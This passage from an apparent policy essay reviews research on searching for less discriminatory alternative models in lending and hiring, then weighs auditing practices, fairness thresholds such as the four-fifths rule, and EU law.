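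Black and colleagues don't promise large improvements. An accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, developers can't know in advance which changes will help, and the search takes staff and computing time. A broader difficulty is deciding which models count as equally good. The researchers let the margin, epsilon (ε), depend on the context. They give 97.8989 and 97.8990 per cent as an example of two indistinguishable accuracy rates, but most useful alternatives will differ by more than that.

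### A search that can come back empty

Most searches try a limited number of models, so a failure to find a better one proves little. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, designed a method that can also show that none exists. It solves this problem:

minimise gap(m), subject to FNR(m) ≤ FNR₀ + ε and FPR(m) ≤ FPR₀ + ε

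For a lender, FNR is the share of good applicants (those who would repay) that the model refuses, and FPR is the share of bad applicants (those who would default) that it approves. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's rates. Limiting both rates protects the lender better than limiting accuracy alone, because a model could keep the same accuracy while refusing fewer good applicants and approving more bad ones, which would cost the lender money.

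A developer who minimises the gap subject to a limit on errors keeps going until the gap can't get any smaller within that limit. The hiring industry's constrained search does the reverse and tends to stop at 0.80.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 tests across three public data sets, two kinds of starting model and three market conditions. They measured the gap between groups in the share of good applicants refused. For every test, they report an alternative with a smaller gap, and in 15 the improvement held up on separate data. In one credit data set, the gap between people with short and long credit histories fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points without raising either error rate.

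Some of the results look too good. The search used 200 of the 1,000 records in the German credit data. In one test, the original model refused 36 per cent of the good applicants among those 200, and the alternative refused none. A model with 56 inputs can come close to memorising 200 people, so the result probably reflects the small sample more than German lending.

The proof that no alternative exists is also narrow, because it covers only linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and only the data in the search. In 14 of the 18 tests, the software proved within the one-hour limit for each test that it had found the best such model. A lender that wanted evidence of good behaviour could search only simple models with a poor set of inputs and truthfully report that it found no alternative.

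### How far the gap can close

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine three objections that a firm might raise to a duty to search. One is that closing the gap must reduce accuracy, which they prove is true only of very accurate models. For example, suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified. Selecting equal numbers of each requires at least 20 mistakes among the 200, so no model with equal selection rates can be more than 90 per cent accurate. A firm whose model is 95 per cent accurate would therefore have to lose some accuracy to equalise the rates. This argument doesn't apply to a firm whose model is 80 per cent accurate, though the available information may not be enough to build a model that closes the gap without losing accuracy.

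Another objection is that the search would take too long. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But Laufer and colleagues show that, with full information about the population, a firm can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law ignored very small improvements, this objection would be much weaker.

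The strongest objection is that a plaintiff who has seen the firm's data can almost always use hindsight to construct a rule that looks better on them. For example, a rule could select exactly the people in the old data who succeeded, and everyone in the new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for hiring. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no definition based only on measured results can exclude such rules, so a court has to ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new people. The duty to search was supposed to make disparate-impact law more precise, but here it depends on a judgment about what is reasonable.

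Firms that search in good faith can also pick the wrong model. Laufer and colleagues repeatedly trained 100 versions of a model on census data and picked the one with the smallest gap on a separate sample. For random forests, a common type of model, this reduced the gap on new data by about one percentage point and slightly improved performance. But the version they picked was the fairest of the 100 only 37 per cent of the time. On the much smaller German data, the search produced no significant improvement and almost never identified the fairest version. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, and a law that punished firms for this would discourage them from searching or keeping records.

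### When to stop

A firm can always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for deciding when it has done enough. The firm states what it costs to train another model and what a reduction in the gap is worth, and stops when the likely gain no longer justifies the cost. After *t* models, if the smallest gap so far is *u*, the average gain from one more is at most

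u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The expression in square brackets is an upper limit on the probability that the next model beats the best one so far. The other factor is *u* because no model can reduce the gap by more than its full size. The limit holds no matter when the firm decides to stop, except with a small probability δ that the firm chooses in advance.

Suppose the smallest gap stays at five percentage points and δ is 5 per cent. If the firm considers another model worth training only for an average gain of at least half a point, it can stop after 70 models. If a tenth of a point is enough, it has to train about 450. Both searches follow the rule, and the difference comes entirely from a value the firm supplied. A firm that overstates its costs can stop early and still produce a valid certificate.

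In practice, short searches may be enough. Hays and colleagues tested the approach on income, employment and mortgage data and found that after about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a per cent. But their certificate covers only repetitions of one training procedure. A firm could appear thorough by retraining the same model a million times without ever considering whether it should use an applicant's university as an input.

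US regulators haven't settled how much a firm should spend on an alternative. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development said an alternative should not impose "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said some increase in cost would not rule an alternative out.

### What lenders do

American lenders have more experience with these searches than employers do. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. The lenders covered by federal law all had staff responsible for fair lending and some procedure for testing models. When a test found a disparity, most removed one input at a time and retrained the model. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models, in which many inputs can carry the same information.

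A few lenders did much more, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those whose performance was within 1 to 2 per cent of the best. This is close to what advocates of a duty to search want, and it shows that at least some large firms could meet such a duty.

The 1 to 2 per cent tolerance is itself a new threshold, and the lender sets it. In the earlier example, the model is 85 per cent accurate with an impact ratio of 0.70, and each rise of 0.05 in the ratio lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The lender can reach a ratio of 0.80 with a tolerance of two points and 0.75 with one point, but stays at 0.70 with zero. In each case, it can report that it adopted the fairest acceptable model.

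Black and colleagues found that lenders nearly always set the tolerance for lost performance ad hoc, after arguments between the staff responsible for fairness and the staff responsible for performance. Several companies allowed no loss at all. One person described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure because the original scored 0.50. Yet some firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or even 5 per cent before retraining it for ordinary business reasons. If firms accept a loss of that size as a model ages, it is hard to see why a smaller loss should rule out a fairer model.

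Many interviewees wanted the regulator to name a figure. A figure would end the arguments and stop firms from choosing zero, but firms could still choose which performance measure it applied to, and lenders already used several. Without a figure, some firms experimented with better methods and others did as little as possible. One engineer said many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search, mainly to satisfy the regulator.

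These accounts come from people willing to talk, and the sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state agencies. The federal government has also since weakened the system they describe. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its main lending regulation, although courts have consistently held that the underlying statute covers it.

### Who checks, and with which data

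Lenders told the interviewers that they worried more about government examiners than about lawsuits. Examiners visit banks regularly and ask to see their tests, whether or not anyone has complained. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, as New York City's enforcement did, but applicants can rarely tell when a tool has treated them unfairly. Regular inspection therefore seems more promising than another statistical test. However, it requires trained staff and depends on which administration is in power. Before the Bureau changed its regulation, it told its examiners to stop pursuing cases based only on statistics.

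An auditor needs data that the developer hasn't already used. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software on images it withholds from developers, which is possible because every such program accepts a photograph. Hiring tools have no such common input, so an auditor could wait until a vendor has finalised its model, then draw a random sample of the employer's most recent applicants. This would prevent the selective testing known as d-hacking, but small employers would have too few applicants for this to work.

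Publication works better if readers can learn something from a missing audit. In New York City, a missing audit has no clear meaning. A central register could require every employer above a certain size to file an audit, a statement that it uses no automated tool, or its reason for claiming an exemption. It could also list audits that employers commissioned and then abandoned. The main risk to employers is legal, because each low ratio would help somebody sue. Some would probably drop their tools to avoid that risk, and the register would need to record when they did.

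Auditors should also publish the range of ratios that could result, depending on the race or sex of applicants for whom it is unknown. Lenders often fill gaps in their data by estimating race from surnames and addresses, a method that federal regulators accepted. This lets lenders test a model when they have no direct information, but Black and colleagues point out that it also gives them a reason not to ask borrowers, who would provide better data.

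Monitoring after deployment shows how a model affects real applicants. But monthly tests at the 5 per cent level would give an even-handed employer a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Some statistical methods stay valid however often someone checks the data, and Hays and colleagues use one for their stopping rule. A vendor could still evade detection by releasing a new version every few months, so that no version accumulates enough applicants to reveal a gap. To prevent this, auditors would have to track the tool across versions.

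Raghavan and Kim add that passing an audit should never protect a firm from a later lawsuit. Immunity would give firms more reason to manipulate the audit.

### Softening the line

A single threshold encourages gaming partly because a small change in the measured number can remove a large obligation. Suppose an employer must spend $400,000 on validating its test if its ratio is below 0.80, and nothing if the ratio is 0.80 or higher. An employer at 0.79 can save $400,000 by raising its ratio by 0.01, and then has no financial reason to raise it further. If the employer instead had to spend $20,000 on validation for each 0.01 by which its ratio fell short of 1.0, it would save $20,000 by moving from 0.79 to 0.80, the same as by moving from 0.89 to 0.90.

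Such a scale would be fairer to employers near the line, but it would penalize firms for gaps that arise by chance. It would also give every firm some reason to adjust its figures, whereas a single threshold gives that reason mainly to firms close to it. A regulator could instead use a few bands, perhaps asking for an explanation below 0.90, a search for alternatives below 0.80 and an outside review below 0.70. Each boundary would still be a threshold, but with less at stake.

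Scheduled revision addresses a different problem: a threshold can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. A statute could make a threshold expire after five years unless the agency published evidence for keeping it. For the four-fifths rule, that evidence might include how often ratios just above and below 0.80 came from tools that failed to predict job performance. The history of chip limits suggests that revisions may follow trade policy more closely than measurement, and firms would lobby over each one. But the agency would have to explain its figure, which the four agencies that adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 never did.

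Requiring a firm to satisfy several measures at once makes gaming harder, since a change that improves the impact ratio may worsen calibration. It also produces more false alarms, and some combinations of measures are impossible to satisfy, as the argument over COMPAS showed. A regulator therefore has to say which measures matter for which decisions instead of leaving the choice to the firm.

### Europe's rule without a ratio

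European Union law sets no official ratio. Its directives on discrimination prohibit a neutral practice that puts a protected group at "a particular disadvantage", unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Claimants can use statistics but don't always need them.

*Seymour-Smith*, decided under an older version of the law, shows how this can work out. Britain protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and in 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice thought that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for long enough. It left the decision to the British courts. The following year a majority of the House of Lords found that the difference was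 considerable, but upheld the condition because the government had justified it. A four-fifths test would have ended the case at once. The standard let judges consider how long the gap had lasted, but litigation over whether 0.89 was too low took nearly a decade.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to recruitment software, which it classes as high-risk. It requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. Technical standards may still reintroduce a number. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows an officially recognised standard on the same point, so if the committee of engineers and company representatives writing such a standard included a ratio, that ratio would become a safe harbour.

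### When a crude number is worth its errors

Kaplow's 1992 article offers a way to choose between a number and a standard. Lawmakers only have to write a rule once, so a rule is more attractive the more often the same question arises. Kaplow also treats whether a rule is fixed in advance and how simple it is as separate questions. Much of the four-fifths rule's inaccuracy comes from its simplicity, and lawmakers could add a confidence interval and an exception for small samples while still fixing the rule in advance.

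A simple test is worth using if it saves more than its additional mistakes cost. Suppose a full investigation of an employer costs $50,000 and reaches the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, while calculating a ratio costs $500 and is wrong 25 per cent of the time. The ratio saves $49,500 per employer but adds 20 mistakes per hundred employers, so it is the better choice if an average mistake costs less than $247,500 ($49,500 divided by 0.20). A mistake that leads an official to open a file and close it again costs far less than that, but one that leaves thousands of qualified people without interviews may cost far more.

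The error rate doesn't stay at 25 per cent once firms know the number and can game it. If they learn to pass without treating anyone better, and the rate rises to 45 per cent, the ratio is worth using only when a mistake costs less than about $124,000. Gaming also weakens Kaplow's argument that frequency favours a simple rule. A question that arises constantly justifies the cost of writing a rule, but it also gives a vendor reason to invest in software that satisfies the rule for hundreds of clients.

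An agency can get most of the saving without using the ratio to make the final decision. If it calculates ratios for 1,000 employers and fully investigates the 200 with the lowest, it spends $10.5 million instead of the $50 million needed to investigate them all. Investigating another 50 at random from those that passed would add $2.5 million. Those 50 cases would show how often bad tools have good ratios, and no firm could be sure of avoiding an investigation by reaching 0.80.
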